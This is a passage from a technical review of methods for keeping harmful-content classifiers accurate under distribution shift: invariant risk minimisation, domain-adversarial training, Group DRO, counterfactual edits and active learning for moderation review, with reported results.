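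A small example shows how this happens. The table gives the average strength of two environmental features in harmful posts. In harmless posts the averages have the opposite sign, and the features vary around their averages by the same amount on every site.

| | Hashtags | Mentions of a group | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training site 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Training site 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| New site | −1 | −1 | −2 |

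Each feature varies between the training sites, but their sum does not. The best weight on the sum is the same on both sites, so IRM treats the sum as a reliable sign of harm. On the new site, the sum predicts harm in the wrong direction. A third training site with feature averages of 2 and 0 would have exposed the problem, because the sum there is 2 instead of 4.

A text classifier may have thousands of environmental features, since topics, slang, formatting and post length could all count. A company is unlikely to have that many sites. It could divide its data further by month, language or forum, but this helps only if the correlations differ between the new slices.

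More environments may not be enough for a non-linear model such as a neural network. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that ignores environmental features near the training environments and uses them everywhere else. Almost no training data lie where it uses them, so IRM's penalty is tiny. On a sufficiently different site where the correlations reverse, this classifier can be wrong on nearly every post. The penalty therefore can't rule out such a classifier, though the result doesn't show that training would produce one. The same argument applies to similar methods, including V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between environments.

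How a developer defines the environments also matters. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained activation probes on the language model Gemma-2B to recognise harmful prompts. In the training data, 95% of the harmful prompts used a disguise such as role-play, and 95% of the harmless ones were plain requests. The two environments were plain prompts and disguised prompts.

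| Training method | Same link as in training | No link | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 94.5% | 70.8% | 46.5% |
| IRM | 94.3% | 71.4% | 47.5% |
| V-REx | 94.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CARE, shared part only | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.5% |

IRM and V-REx made almost no difference. For IRM, the test's design may explain this, because prompt style both defined the environments and served as the shortcut. Disguised prompts were harmful more often, so a probe that scores them all higher correctly reflects that difference. The same weights can then be best in both environments, so IRM does not penalise the shortcut. In the toxicity experiment, by contrast, each environment contained comments with and without the identity, and the strength of the link between identity and toxicity varied across environments.

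CARE, the new method in the same paper, learns one direction in the model's internal states for all environments and a separate correction for each. On new data, the probe can use the shared direction alone. This worked much better on Gemma-2B, but a similar probe on the larger model Qwen2.5-7B was right at most 51.5% of the time when the link reversed.

For toxicity, each environment contained statements targeting one group, and 65% of the training statements were about LGBTQ people. When another group dominated the test data, IRM was about 6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary logistic regression on one layer of GPT-2 and 2 points more accurate on Ministral-3B. These results give little reason to expect IRM to help reliably.

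### Domain-adversarial training at OpenAI

IRM is meant to keep the relation between features and labels the same across environments, while domain-adversarial training is meant to make the features themselves look the same, whatever the label. Domain-adversarial training needs no harm labels from the target, so a company can use it as soon as it has some traffic there. It also doesn't need a list of suspect features, unlike independence penalties derived from a causal graph.

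OpenAI used this method for the moderation classifier that Markov and colleagues described in 2022. Its public training data was mostly short texts from sources such as Wikipedia and Twitter. A classifier trained only on that data did badly on production inputs, which were usually much longer and often contained a prompt with several worked examples.

The model has three parts. A feature extractor turns a text into a list of numbers, a classification head predicts the types of harm, and a domain critic gives each list a score. The critic learns to make its average score for public texts as different as possible from its average score for production texts:

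L_d = | average critic score on public texts − average critic score on production texts |

The extractor learns to make this difference small while still supporting accurate classification. With L_c for the ordinary classification loss, the full objective is

min over extractor and classification head of [ L_c + λ × max over critic of L_d ]

The critic could increase the difference without learning anything, by multiplying all its scores by a large number. OpenAI therefore kept each of the critic's parameters between −0.01 and 0.01. It set λ to 0.01.

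Markov and colleagues compared domain-adversarial training with ordinary training on three datasets. The first had about 90,000 labelled public examples. The second added 69,000 synthetic examples, and the third also added 60,000 labelled production examples. The domain-adversarial models also trained on 100,000 unlabelled production examples. The table gives AUPRC on production data for the first and third datasets.

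| Type of harm | Public labels, ordinary | Public labels, adversarial | With production labels, ordinary | With production labels, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.730 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.529 | 0.640 | 0.633 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.369 | 0.453 | 0.482 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.621 | 0.632 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.759 | 0.911 | 0.936 |
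| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.643 | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.443 | 0.533 |

With public labels only, adversarial training improved every category and raised the average AUPRC from 0.38 to 0.53. The self-harm score rose from 0.063 to 0.281. With production labels added, the average rose only from 0.71 to 0.73. The self-harm score rose from 0.621 to 0.632, but the hate score fell from 0.843 to 0.818, and the scores for sexual content and violence also fell slightly. The hate score also fell with the synthetic examples but no production labels, from 0.551 to 0.476.

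Small differences for rare harms may be noise. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.09% of randomly selected production texts, so if the validation set's roughly 5,500 production examples were a random sample, only about five involved self-harm. The drop for hate is less likely to be noise, but it is also an average over only three training runs.

The method can make the classifier worse because the critic does not use harm labels. Suppose half of the public texts are harmful and 1% of production texts are. If the extractor made the two sets of features indistinguishable, any classifier using them would flag the same share of both. A classifier that flagged exactly the harmful half of the public texts would also flag half of production, with a precision there of at most 2%. OpenAI's small λ only pushes the model in this direction, but matching the features still conflicts with classifying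 accurately whenever prevalence differs. Markov and colleagues suspect that the model could not learn features that worked very well for both sources.

Adversarial training therefore seems most useful before a company has labels from its own traffic. It can also make the first round of labelling more productive if the company uses active learning, as OpenAI did, because the current classifier then helps to choose the examples that people label. After that round, a developer should check each type of harm separately before keeping the critic.

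### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, doesn't try to find stable features at all. It minimises the loss of whichever group the classifier currently handles worst:

min over f of max over groups g of R_g(f)

Here R_g is the average loss on group g. In practice, training gives more weight to groups with high loss and updates the weights as the losses change. Group DRO therefore allows more errors on common kinds of post if this reduces errors on a rare kind, such as posts in a dialect.

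Last-layer retraining takes less work. A developer trains the whole network normally, then replaces its last layer with a new one trained on held-out data. This can help because the network has often learned both the real signs of harm and the shortcuts, and the last layer determines how much each counts. In the original version, deep feature reweighting (DFR), the held-out data has equal numbers of examples from each group. Balancing the groups requires group labels, but only for this smaller set. The method can't add anything the network never learned, such as the meaning of a new insult.

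In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why last-layer retraining works even when the held-out data are not balanced by group. They varied the size of minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of majority groups, separately in the training data and the held-out data. Retraining substantially improved performance on the worst group only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. On Civil Comments, the result was close to that of training the whole network on data with the same balance. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the balance of the data, and retraining the last layer is a way to obtain it with little compute.

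### Results on CivilComments-WILDS

Researchers usually compare these methods on CivilComments-WILDS, a version of Civil Comments with 448,000 comments. It combines eight identities with the two labels to make 16 groups, such as toxic comments that mention Muslims. Its scores are not directly comparable with those from the four-group version, which Idrissi and colleagues used.

In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) compiled results for the version with 16 groups. The table shows some of these results.

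| Method | Data that need group labels | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 58.6% | 92.1% |
| DFR, using training data | Training and validation | 58.0% | 92.0% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 69.0% | 89.9% |
| POTER | Validation | 71.0% | 89.9% |
| MARLA | Validation | 72.9% | 90.9% |

POTER, Jo and colleagues' own method, gives more weight to training examples that resemble a small reference set drawn from under-represented groups. MARLA, from *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), finds the directions in the network's features along which errors concentrate and corrects the scores only along those directions. DFR did not help here, perhaps because the new last layer learned from training comments that the network had already fitted.

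Even the best method misclassifies more than a quarter of the comments in its worst group. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that most methods have difficulty exceeding a worst-group accuracy in the low 70s (percent) on this benchmark.

The improvement over ordinary training (ERM) is also uncertain, because the baseline varies so much. ERM's worst-group accuracy is 58.6% in Jo and colleagues' table and 63.7% in the 2025 paper, while Gourabathina and colleagues report 63.2% and 48.0% in two experiments. These differences are larger than the gap between Group DRO and MARLA, so comparing methods means little unless they share a baseline.

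Some of the gain may have little to do with identity. Weighting the two classes equally, which requires no group information, did about as well in *WILDS* as Group DRO does here. Toxic comments are a small minority of the data, so a classifier trained in the ordinary way can miss many of them and still have high average accuracy. A classifier that catches more toxic comments of every kind will have a higher worst-group score even if it still relies on identity terms.

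### Groups nobody listed and labels that are wrong

A moderation team may not know which groups its classifier will perform poorly on. Gourabathina and colleagues simulated this by revealing one identity at a time during development and then measuring the lowest accuracy across all identities. The columns show which identity the developers knew about.

| Method | Black | LGBTQ | Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|
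| ERM | 48.0% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| Group DRO | 66.7% | 62.9% | 63.3% |
| IRM | 67.0% | 64.4% | 63.6% |
| DFR | 66.5% | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| MARLA | 66.1% | 66.8% | 65.2% |

All four methods beat ERM by about 15 points or more, even though most of the identities were hidden. Their scores varied by up to 4.5 points between runs, so the differences among them are mostly too small to matter. The partial list was still useful, possibly because correcting the balance of toxic and non-toxic comments about one identity helps with the others.

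However, Gourabathina and colleagues prove that Group DRO can harm a group that its developers leave out. The invented error rates below show how.

| | Share of posts | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard language | 90% | 5% | 12% |
| Known dialect | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| Unlisted dialect | 5% | 10% | 45% |
| All posts | 100% | 7% | 14% |

Ordinary training would choose A. Group DRO with only the first two groups would choose B, because B's worst error rate on them is 20%, compared with 40% for A. The error rate on the unlisted dialect would then be 45% instead of 10%. If the developers listed all three groups, Group DRO would choose A.

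Mistakes in logged labels also cause problems for methods that concentrate on high losses. A mislabelled post often has a high loss because the classifier's prediction is correct. Jo and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the background is a shortcut for predicting the type of bird. When they reversed a random 10% of the training labels, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 72.9%. With 30% reversed, it fell to 52.2%, while POTER's was 85.3%.

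They did not repeat the test on toxic comments, where the effect could be larger or smaller. But a 10% error rate is plausible for some moderation labels, and POTER's advantage depended on a correctly labelled validation set. A company planning to use Group DRO on its logs should therefore first have careful reviewers check a sample from each group, especially the examples with the highest loss.

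### New platforms

CivilComments-WILDS tests what *WILDS* calls subpopulation shift. Every group in the test data also appears in training, and only the proportions matter. A high score shows that a classifier treats familiar groups of news-site comments more evenly, but not that it would work on a gaming chat or a social network in another country, where groups, topics and formats may all be new. *WILDS* treats that problem separately, as domain generalisation.

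There is less evidence on new sources of harmful content, and it is less encouraging. Karlekar and colleagues tested their Gemma-2B probes for harmful prompts on 400 prompts from WildGuard, a dataset not used in training. Half of the prompts were harmful, and half used disguises. Ordinary logistic regression classified 65.7% of them correctly, IRM 66.3%, V-REx 66.5% and Group DRO 65.8%. CARE's shared direction reached 79.7%, so better results are possible, but this is one dataset and one small model.

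A company with several sites can run a more relevant test on its own data. It can train on all but one site, choose every setting without looking at the site it left out, and then use that site to compare each method with ordinary training. Repeating this for every site would show whether each method helps consistently or only where the sites are alike.

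## Can a classifier be taught to ignore features that should not matter?

Developers can make a classifier rely less on a feature if they can name it and either record it or edit it. Training penalties need only a record of the feature, but the theory behind them doesn't fit logged moderation labels, and a classifier can satisfy them even if its scores for individual comments still depend on the feature. Training on edited examples is more direct and has often helped, but some edits are unnatural or change the correct label, and they don't address shortcuts that nobody thought to vary.

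### Two versions of one comment

A classifier may give "My gay neighbour complained about the noise again" a higher score than the same sentence with "straight". Neither version is harmful, so the scores should match. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this expectation into a definition. Let Z be the attribute that shouldn't matter, here the group mentioned. Let X(z) be the comment as it would read if Z had the value z and everything else stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

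f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

IRM uses data from several sources to find a relation that is stable across them. This definition instead applies to each comment separately, so training a classifier to satisfy it requires only one source, as long as the data include Z.

A developer has to choose carefully which features, Z, the classifier should ignore. Under most hate speech policies, calling a religious group foolish is different from calling a blanket foolish, so the classifier should consider whether a sentence is about a group of people but usually ignore which group it is.

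### What an invariant classifier looks like in ordinary data

A log contains only one version of each comment, so it can't show directly whether a classifier is invariant. Veitch and colleagues instead derive patterns that an invariant classifier must produce in ordinary data. The right pattern depends on the direction of cause and effect and on why Z and the label Y are correlated:

- If the text causes the label, and Z and Y are confounded but there is no selection, the score must be independent of Z.
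- If the text causes the label, Z and Y are linked by selection but not confounding, and the link is "purely spurious", the score must be independent of Z among items with the same label.
- If the label causes the text, the score must also be independent of Z among items with the same label.

"Purely spurious" means that, once Z is known, the part of the text that Z doesn't affect contains everything the text reveals about the label.

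For logged labels, the text causes the label, because a reviewer reads the post before deciding. Eisenstein notes that the direction of causation is often debatable, since a writer may have had the label in mind. The label clearly causes the text when a developer asks a language model for a harmful prompt and labels the result "harmful". A training set that combines logs with such prompts contains examples of both causal directions.

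An invented example shows why the reason for the correlation matters. Suppose 20% of comments contain an insult, whether or not they mention a certain group. The ideal classifier flags every insult and ignores the mention. Now consider three ways in which the log could link mentions to harmful labels:

- **Confounding:** All comments with the mention come from a site with strict reviewers, who mark every insult and 20% of the other comments as harmful. Reviewers of the remaining comments mark only insults.
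- **Selection:** All reviewers mark only insults. But among comments with the mention, users report insults four times as often as other comments, and only reported comments get a label.
- **Both:** The strict reviewers and the selective reports occur together.

The table shows how often the ideal classifier would flag comments in each log.

| Cause of the link | All comments with the mention | All comments without it | Comments labelled harmful, with the mention | Comments labelled harmful, without it |
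|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding | 20% | 20% | 56% | 100% |
| Selection | 50% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 50% | 20% | 83% | 100% |

Under confounding, the ideal classifier flags the two groups equally often overall, but not among comments labeled harmful. Under selection, it flags them equally often among comments labeled harmful, but not overall. When confounding and selection are both present, it flags the groups at different rates both overall and among comments labeled harmful.

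### From conditions to penalties

To train for one of these conditions, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

training objective = classification loss + λ × penalty

The marginal penalty is D(scores when Z = 0, scores when Z = 1), where D is the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero only when they are the same. The conditional penalty is the sum of two such distances, one calculated for items labelled harmful and the other for items labelled harmless. Fairness researchers call the condition behind the marginal penalty demographic parity and the one behind the conditional penalty equalised odds.

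Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties with BERT. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" in product reviews so that they carried information about a random Z. The label was the review's score, which they treated as a cause of the text. Reversing the alteration changed 1.4% of predictions with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the best version of the marginal penalty.

In another experiment, the task was to predict whether readers found a review helpful, and Z was whether its star rating was high or low. Here the text caused the label, and the researchers used confounding to link Z to the label. When they reversed the link in the test data, a classifier trained the ordinary way did worse than chance. The marginal penalty made accuracy more stable but lowered it somewhat on data like the training set.

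Using the wrong penalty can make a classifier less robust. When a classifier predicted whether a product was tagged as clothing, the conditional penalty was the right one because the product category influenced the text. The marginal penalty made the classifier more sensitive to changes in sentiment words.

Under certain conditions, the theory also guarantees that the invariant classifier with the lowest loss on the training data has the lowest loss of any invariant classifier on the new data. One condition is that the share of each label stays the same, so the guarantee doesn't cover a change in the prevalence of harm.

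### Why moderation logs fit neither case

Moderation logs probably contain both confounding and selection, as in the last row of the table. In that case, either penalty would push training away from the ideal classifier.

Even without selection, a site can influence both whether people mention a group and how abusive the rest of their language is. Veitch and colleagues' theory assumes that the part of the text unaffected by Z is independent of Z, and they warn that their method discards too much information when this assumption fails. In the earlier example with two sites, 30% of posts containing "gay" and 10% of the others were harmful, so a perfect classifier would flag posts at those rates. The marginal penalty would push the two rates together, and the classifier could bring them closer only by missing harmful posts with the word or flagging harmless posts without it.

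Slurs violate the "purely spurious" assumption, because the choice of slur depends on the group and also affects whether the post is harmful. An invariant classifier must ignore any part of the text that Z influences, even if that part is useful on every site. For these reasons, neither guarantee strictly applies to a moderation log. A developer can still try the penalties, but must test the classifier on edited posts to find out whether they helped.

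### Equal rates can hide unequal treatment

A classifier can satisfy both conditions and still be far from invariant. Suppose 1,000 comments mention group A and 1,000 mention group B. Each set contains 100 insults and 100 threats, all harmful, and 800 harmless comments. A classifier that flags only insults about A and threats about B has these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Insults flagged | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
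| Threats flagged | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 0 of 800 | 0 of 800 |
| All comments flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful comments flagged | 50% | 50% |

Both penalties are zero, yet changing the group would reverse the decision on every harmful comment.

Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves the stronger result that no set of independence conditions bounds how often a classifier's decision would stay the same if Z changed. The classifier's flag rate does give a bound, but it isn't much use when harm is rare. If the classifier flags 1% of comments about each group, at least 98% of decisions must stay the same, but it could still be true that it would have left up every comment it flagged if the group had been different.

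Fawkes and Evans also show that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant classifier can use only features that Z doesn't influence. If Z influences every feature, the classifier must give every input the same score. This could be a problem for a broad attribute such as the writer's dialect, which may affect word choice, spelling and grammar throughout a post. Invariance to a single swapped word is a more realistic aim.

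### Training on edited examples

A developer can create versions of comments that are missing from the training data and train on them. One kind changes something irrelevant, such as the group mentioned, and keeps the label. Another changes only what makes the comment harmful and reverses the label, so the irrelevant words appear equally often with both labels. For instance, if each of OpenAI's 21 examples containing "all immigrants" had a counterpart with the opposite label, the phrase alone would no longer predict hate.

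Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, automated label-reversing edits for film and book reviews. Their method starts with words that strongly predict the label. It keeps a word if the data contain two nearly identical sentences with opposite labels, one with that word and one with a different word in its place. For example, it might keep "boring" because "This was a boring book" appears in a negative review and "This was an amazing book" appears in a positive one. The method then replaces each kept word in a review with an antonym from a dictionary and reverses the review's label.

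The table shows the accuracy of a logistic regression on ordinary reviews and on reviews that people had edited to reverse their meaning.

| Edited examples added to training | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, edited | Book reviews, original | Book reviews, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 61.5% | 88.8% | 51.4% |
| Automatic | 74.2% | 74.4% | 86.6% | 62.4% |
| Automatic, using words chosen by people | 77.3% | 85.7% | 75.2% | 72.0% |
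| Written by people | 81.8% | 86.9% | not tested | not tested |

Automatic edits improved accuracy on the edited reviews by 11 to 13 points but lowered it on the originals. For film reviews, a list of 282 words chosen by people worked almost as well on the edited reviews as 1,707 handwritten edits, and most of the benefit came from the first 100 or so words. The handwritten edits did not lower accuracy on the originals.

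Replacing words with their antonyms suits reviews better than content moderation. "Boring" has an obvious opposite, but a threat or a coded insult often doesn't, and replacing one word may leave the rest of the comment abusive.

### OpenAI's curated examples

OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier used sentences built from templates. Markov and colleagues filled the gap in sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as "black blanket", which made it safe. Neither the insult nor the word "black" is then enough to predict hate, so the classifier has to learn the combination of an insult and a demographic group.

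Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples to the public training data raised the AUPRC for hate on production data from 0.417 to 0.551. Markov and colleagues attribute the gain to the contrast between subjects in these examples. But they don't compare them with 69,000 examples that lack the contrast, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

Results for other types of harm were mixed. AUPRC rose from 0.393 to 0.570 for threatening hate but fell from 0.165 to 0.093 for graphic violence, although the validation set probably contained few examples of graphic violence. The quality of the machine-written examples mattered more than their quantity. Performance got worse when the researchers added twice as many of them as they had labelled examples and took each label from the prompt or from the examples in it. Labels from real traffic helped hate detection far more than machine-written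 examples did, raising its AUPRC to 0.843.

### Pairs written by language models

Language models can now write more natural edits, and a second model can check them. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad et al., 2026) used this approach to train Qwen3-8B to judge whether responses met a given criterion. For each labelled response, one model wrote a similar response to the same query that should get the opposite label. A second model compared the two in both orders, and the researchers kept the pair only if that model chose the right response both times. Qwen3-8B learned both to label single responses and to identify which response in a pair met the criterion.

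Training with pairs gave small gains over training without them on the two criteria closest to harm classification. Macro F1 rose from 89.4 to 91.3 for criminality and from 88.6 to 89.6 for safety leakage. The test data came from the same sources as the training data, so these results don't show whether the pairs help under distribution shift.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a much larger effort at the company Astroware AI. The training data for its guard model included 155,769 harmless "twins" of harmful prompts. Each twin keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but has a legitimate purpose, such as journalism, law or forensic work. A harmful prompt about arson might have a twin about how investigators detect accelerants. The smaller version of the model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, higher than open guard models with up to 27 billion parameters.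 But the training set also included attack patterns, everyday prompts and translations into 46 languages, so the score doesn't show how much the twins contributed.

*SafetyPairs* (2025) applied the same idea to images and found that pairs differing only in what makes one image unsafe can help a guard model learn from fewer examples. The image-editing models used to make the pairs made mistakes, so the method needs an automatic check and sometimes a second attempt at the edit.

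Training only on edited pairs can make a model worse at its original task. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained a model to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Training only on pairs raised the share of pairs with both members classified correctly from 63.5% to 81.0%, but lowered accuracy on the original data from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of original examples, resampled on each pass through the data, gave the same gain and kept accuracy on the original data at 88.4%. The test pairs came from the same editing process as the training pairs, so the gain on other kinds of edit may be smaller.

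### Averaging over edits without retraining

If retraining is impractical, an operator can make the edits when a new comment arrives. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating a version of each text for every value of the shortcut and averaging the model's predictions. If the edits are perfect, the set of versions is the same whichever one the user wrote, so the average prediction is also the same.

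Suppose one identity term is three times as common in harmful training comments as in harmless ones, and another is equally common in both. In Matton and colleagues' theoretical model, the first term triples the odds of harm. A comment that should score 25% then scores 50% with the first term and 25% with the second, and averaging the two scores gives both versions 37.5%. Averaging with fixed weights ranks comments correctly, but the scores can be wrong. If a platform averages scores only for comments that contain a listed term, this comment will still score higher than an equally harmful one without a term.

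The experiments used two tasks unrelated to harm and reversed the shortcut's link with the label in the test data. On occupation prediction, where gender was the shortcut, models fine-tuned only on labels ranked a random pair correctly 38% of the time without the method and 94.5% with it, which matched training on balanced data. On grading maths solutions, where the shortcut was the user's stated opinion, the method raised this rate from 8% to 68%, compared with 79% for balanced training. The method requires a known list of shortcut values, and each value adds another call to the classifier.

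### When edits go wrong

Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, compared four ways of swapping group terms in Dutch posts while keeping the original label. They then measured how much a classifier's predictions changed (lower is better) when they inserted different group terms into short phrases such as "hug [group]" and "destroy [group]".

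| Edited posts added to training | Change on harmless phrases | Change on toxic phrases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Language model chooses the new term | 0.011 | 0.26 |
| Language model uses a fixed list | 0.001 | 0.32 |
| Every listed term, keeping only likely sentences | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| Dictionary of similar terms | 0.003 | 0.28 |

All four methods nearly eliminated differences between groups on harmless phrases but increased them on toxic ones. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic edits added noise. Differences on toxic phrases may also have been smaller before retraining because the original classifier flagged more content, and a classifier that flags nearly every toxic phrase flags them at similar rates for all groups. The original caught 91% of offensive posts in the test data, while the retrained versions caught about 80%.

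Some of the edits made no sense. The fixed list turned "coming out as a woman" into "coming out as old". It also changed a Dutch idiom for discrediting someone, literally "to make someone black", into "to make someone white". When the language model chose freely, it replaced a football club's colours with terms for levels of education.

A fluent edit can still have the wrong label. "They should go back to their own country" is a familiar attack on immigrants, but a reviewer may judge it differently if the target is the local majority. Copying the original label would then teach the classifier a mistake. Someone who knows the policy should therefore check a sample of edits for each group, including those a language model has approved.

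Even perfect edits don't stop a classifier from relying on features that nobody thought to vary. OpenAI's testers discovered the effect of the "#" symbol only by trying out the trained model. Astroware AI introduced a new shortcut by translating only harmful prompts. An early version of its classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm and confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". The company fixed this by translating both members of each pair.

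The harmless twins could create a similar problem if most of them sound like journalism or legal research, because a classifier may learn to treat that style as safe and miss harmful requests written in the same way. *HaloGuard 1.0* reduces this risk by applying the same role-play frames and formatting to both prompts in a pair. It also keeps each pair, with all its variants and translations, entirely in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, a model could do well on a test prompt because it had been trained on that prompt's twin.

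## Which new labels should be collected after a shift?

After a shift, a company should use most of its reviews on content with high or uncertain classifier scores, and keep some for a random sample of everything else. Choosing content by score finds far more harmful examples for the same effort, but it misses harmful content that the classifier gives low scores. Old labels usually remain useful unless the policy has changed.

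### Four ways to spend a review budget

Active learning uses the current classifier to help choose which examples to label. After two rounds of retraining on the invented platform, 1,000 of 100,000 posts contain a new spelling of a listed insult. Half of these are harmful, but the classifier scores all 1,000 near zero. To illustrate the effects of active learning, the table shows what reviewers would see, on average, if the company could afford 2,290 reviews.

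| How the company chooses | Listed insult | Coded phrase | New spelling | Other posts | Harmful posts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 23 | 183 | 23 | 2,061 | 43 |
| Highest scores | 1,000 | 1,290 | 0 | 0 | 629 |
| Scores nearest 50% | 1,000 | 1,290 | 0 | 0 | 629 |
| 2,000 highest scores, 290 at random from posts the classifier would let through | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 287 | 602 |

Random sampling shows how often each kind of post is harmful and adds no selection bias to the next log, but 98% of the reviews go to harmless posts.

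Reviewing the highest-scoring posts removes the most harm now and shows how often the classifier's flags are right. But the next log will then overstate how common harm is (27% of reviewed posts, compared with 1.9% on the platform) and contain no low-scoring posts.

Reviewing posts with uncertain scores is meant to teach the classifier where the boundary between harmful and harmless posts lies. In this example, it selects the same posts as reviewing the highest scores, because posts with a listed insult score 50% and no post scores higher. If some insults scored 95%, it would skip them. The next log would then have too few clearly harmful and clearly harmless posts, and a classifier tested on it would look less accurate than it is. Borderline posts can also take more work to label. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled Bluesky posts and agreed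 on every post in the "safe" subset, but a third annotator had to settle 120 disagreements about "near-moderated" posts.

The strategy in the last row adds deliberate exploration. It finds 27 fewer harmful posts than labeling the highest-scoring posts does, but it has about an 80% chance of finding at least one harmful post with the new spelling. One example won't improve the classifier much, but a reviewer who notices it can search for more. In later weighted estimates, each exploratory label will represent about 314 posts.

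Exploration can still use the scores. Insurers usually investigate the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) found in simulations that this rule could leave the insurer with a permanently wrong model. Drawing claims at random in proportion to their predicted chance of fraud appeared to lead to the right one, though the general conditions for this are a conjecture. Under such a rule, a post with a score of 0.1% is one five-hundredth as likely to be drawn as a post with a score of 50%. A post with a score of exactly zero would never be drawn, so a moderation company would need to add a minimum probability.

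A reviewer can label a post even if the platform blocks it, so exploring is less risky in moderation than in hiring, which Wei (2020) discusses in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*. Some research on moderation nevertheless assumes that a system has to publish a post to learn whether it is harmful. In *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) simulated a system that receives a reward of 1 for publishing a harmless post, −0.5 for publishing hate and 0.5 for blocking anything. Blocking has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of hate exceeds a third, but the system learns nothing from a blocked post. Their method explores by randomly drawing a model that is plausible given the data so far and acting on it, and it did 5% better than an earlier method of this kind.

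All these methods can choose only from content the company has kept. *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026) describes factories that save few images of healthy products because storage is limited, so their storage rules limit which images can be labelled. Similarly, a company that stores only flagged conversations cannot select unflagged ones for labelling.

### What OpenAI's experiment found

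OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier faced a large shift from public datasets to production traffic. For each round of labelling, Markov and colleagues drew a large random sample from production and scored it with the latest model. They then selected examples in three ways: at random, at random from those scoring above a threshold for each type of harm, and by choosing those with scores closest to 0.5.

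To make the selection more varied, the team also grouped examples by metadata and weighted each group by the square root of its size. If one group had 10,000 examples and another had 100, the ratio between them would fall from 100:1 to 10:1. The team changed the mix of the three methods over time, depending on how the data had changed and which types of harm most needed work.

They compared this strategy with random sampling alone, starting with 6,000 labelled public examples and running three rounds. In each round they trained a model, scored 500,000 production samples, chose about 2,000 to label and added them to the training set. The table shows what share of the selected samples were undesired and how many that would be in a round of 2,000 labels.

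| Type of content | Random sampling | Active learning | Expected in 2,000 random labels | Expected in 2,000 active-learning labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | about 40% | 68 | 800 |
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 30 | 511 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 3 | 62 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 2 | 37 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | under 1 | 13 |

Markov and colleagues report that after three rounds, active learning had improved AUPRC more than random sampling for every type of harm, with improvements of up to ten times for rare types. The validation set came from production, so the gain applies to the traffic the classifier was built for.

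The random stream keeps part of the training data matched to the distribution in production. The other two streams select examples using the model's scores, so they would rarely include harm that the model confidently scores as safe. But a random stream yields few rare examples. If a tenth of each round's labels were random, those 200 labels would include a case of self-harm about once every five or six rounds.

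The experiment compares the whole mixture with random sampling, so it doesn't show how much each stream contributed or what share should be random. Markov and colleagues also didn't test diversity sampling, which picks examples unlike one another, because it needed too much computing power.

### When reviewers can't keep up

The best use of a review also depends on how many posts are already waiting. Lykouris and Weng study this with a version of learning to defer, in which an algorithm either decides a case itself or passes it to a person. When a post arrives, their algorithm decides whether to leave it up for now and whether to add it to the review queue. Whenever a reviewer is free, the algorithm chooses the next post to review.

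Suppose first that the algorithm knows how harmful each type of post tends to be. If nobody reviews a post, the expected loss is

r × ℓ

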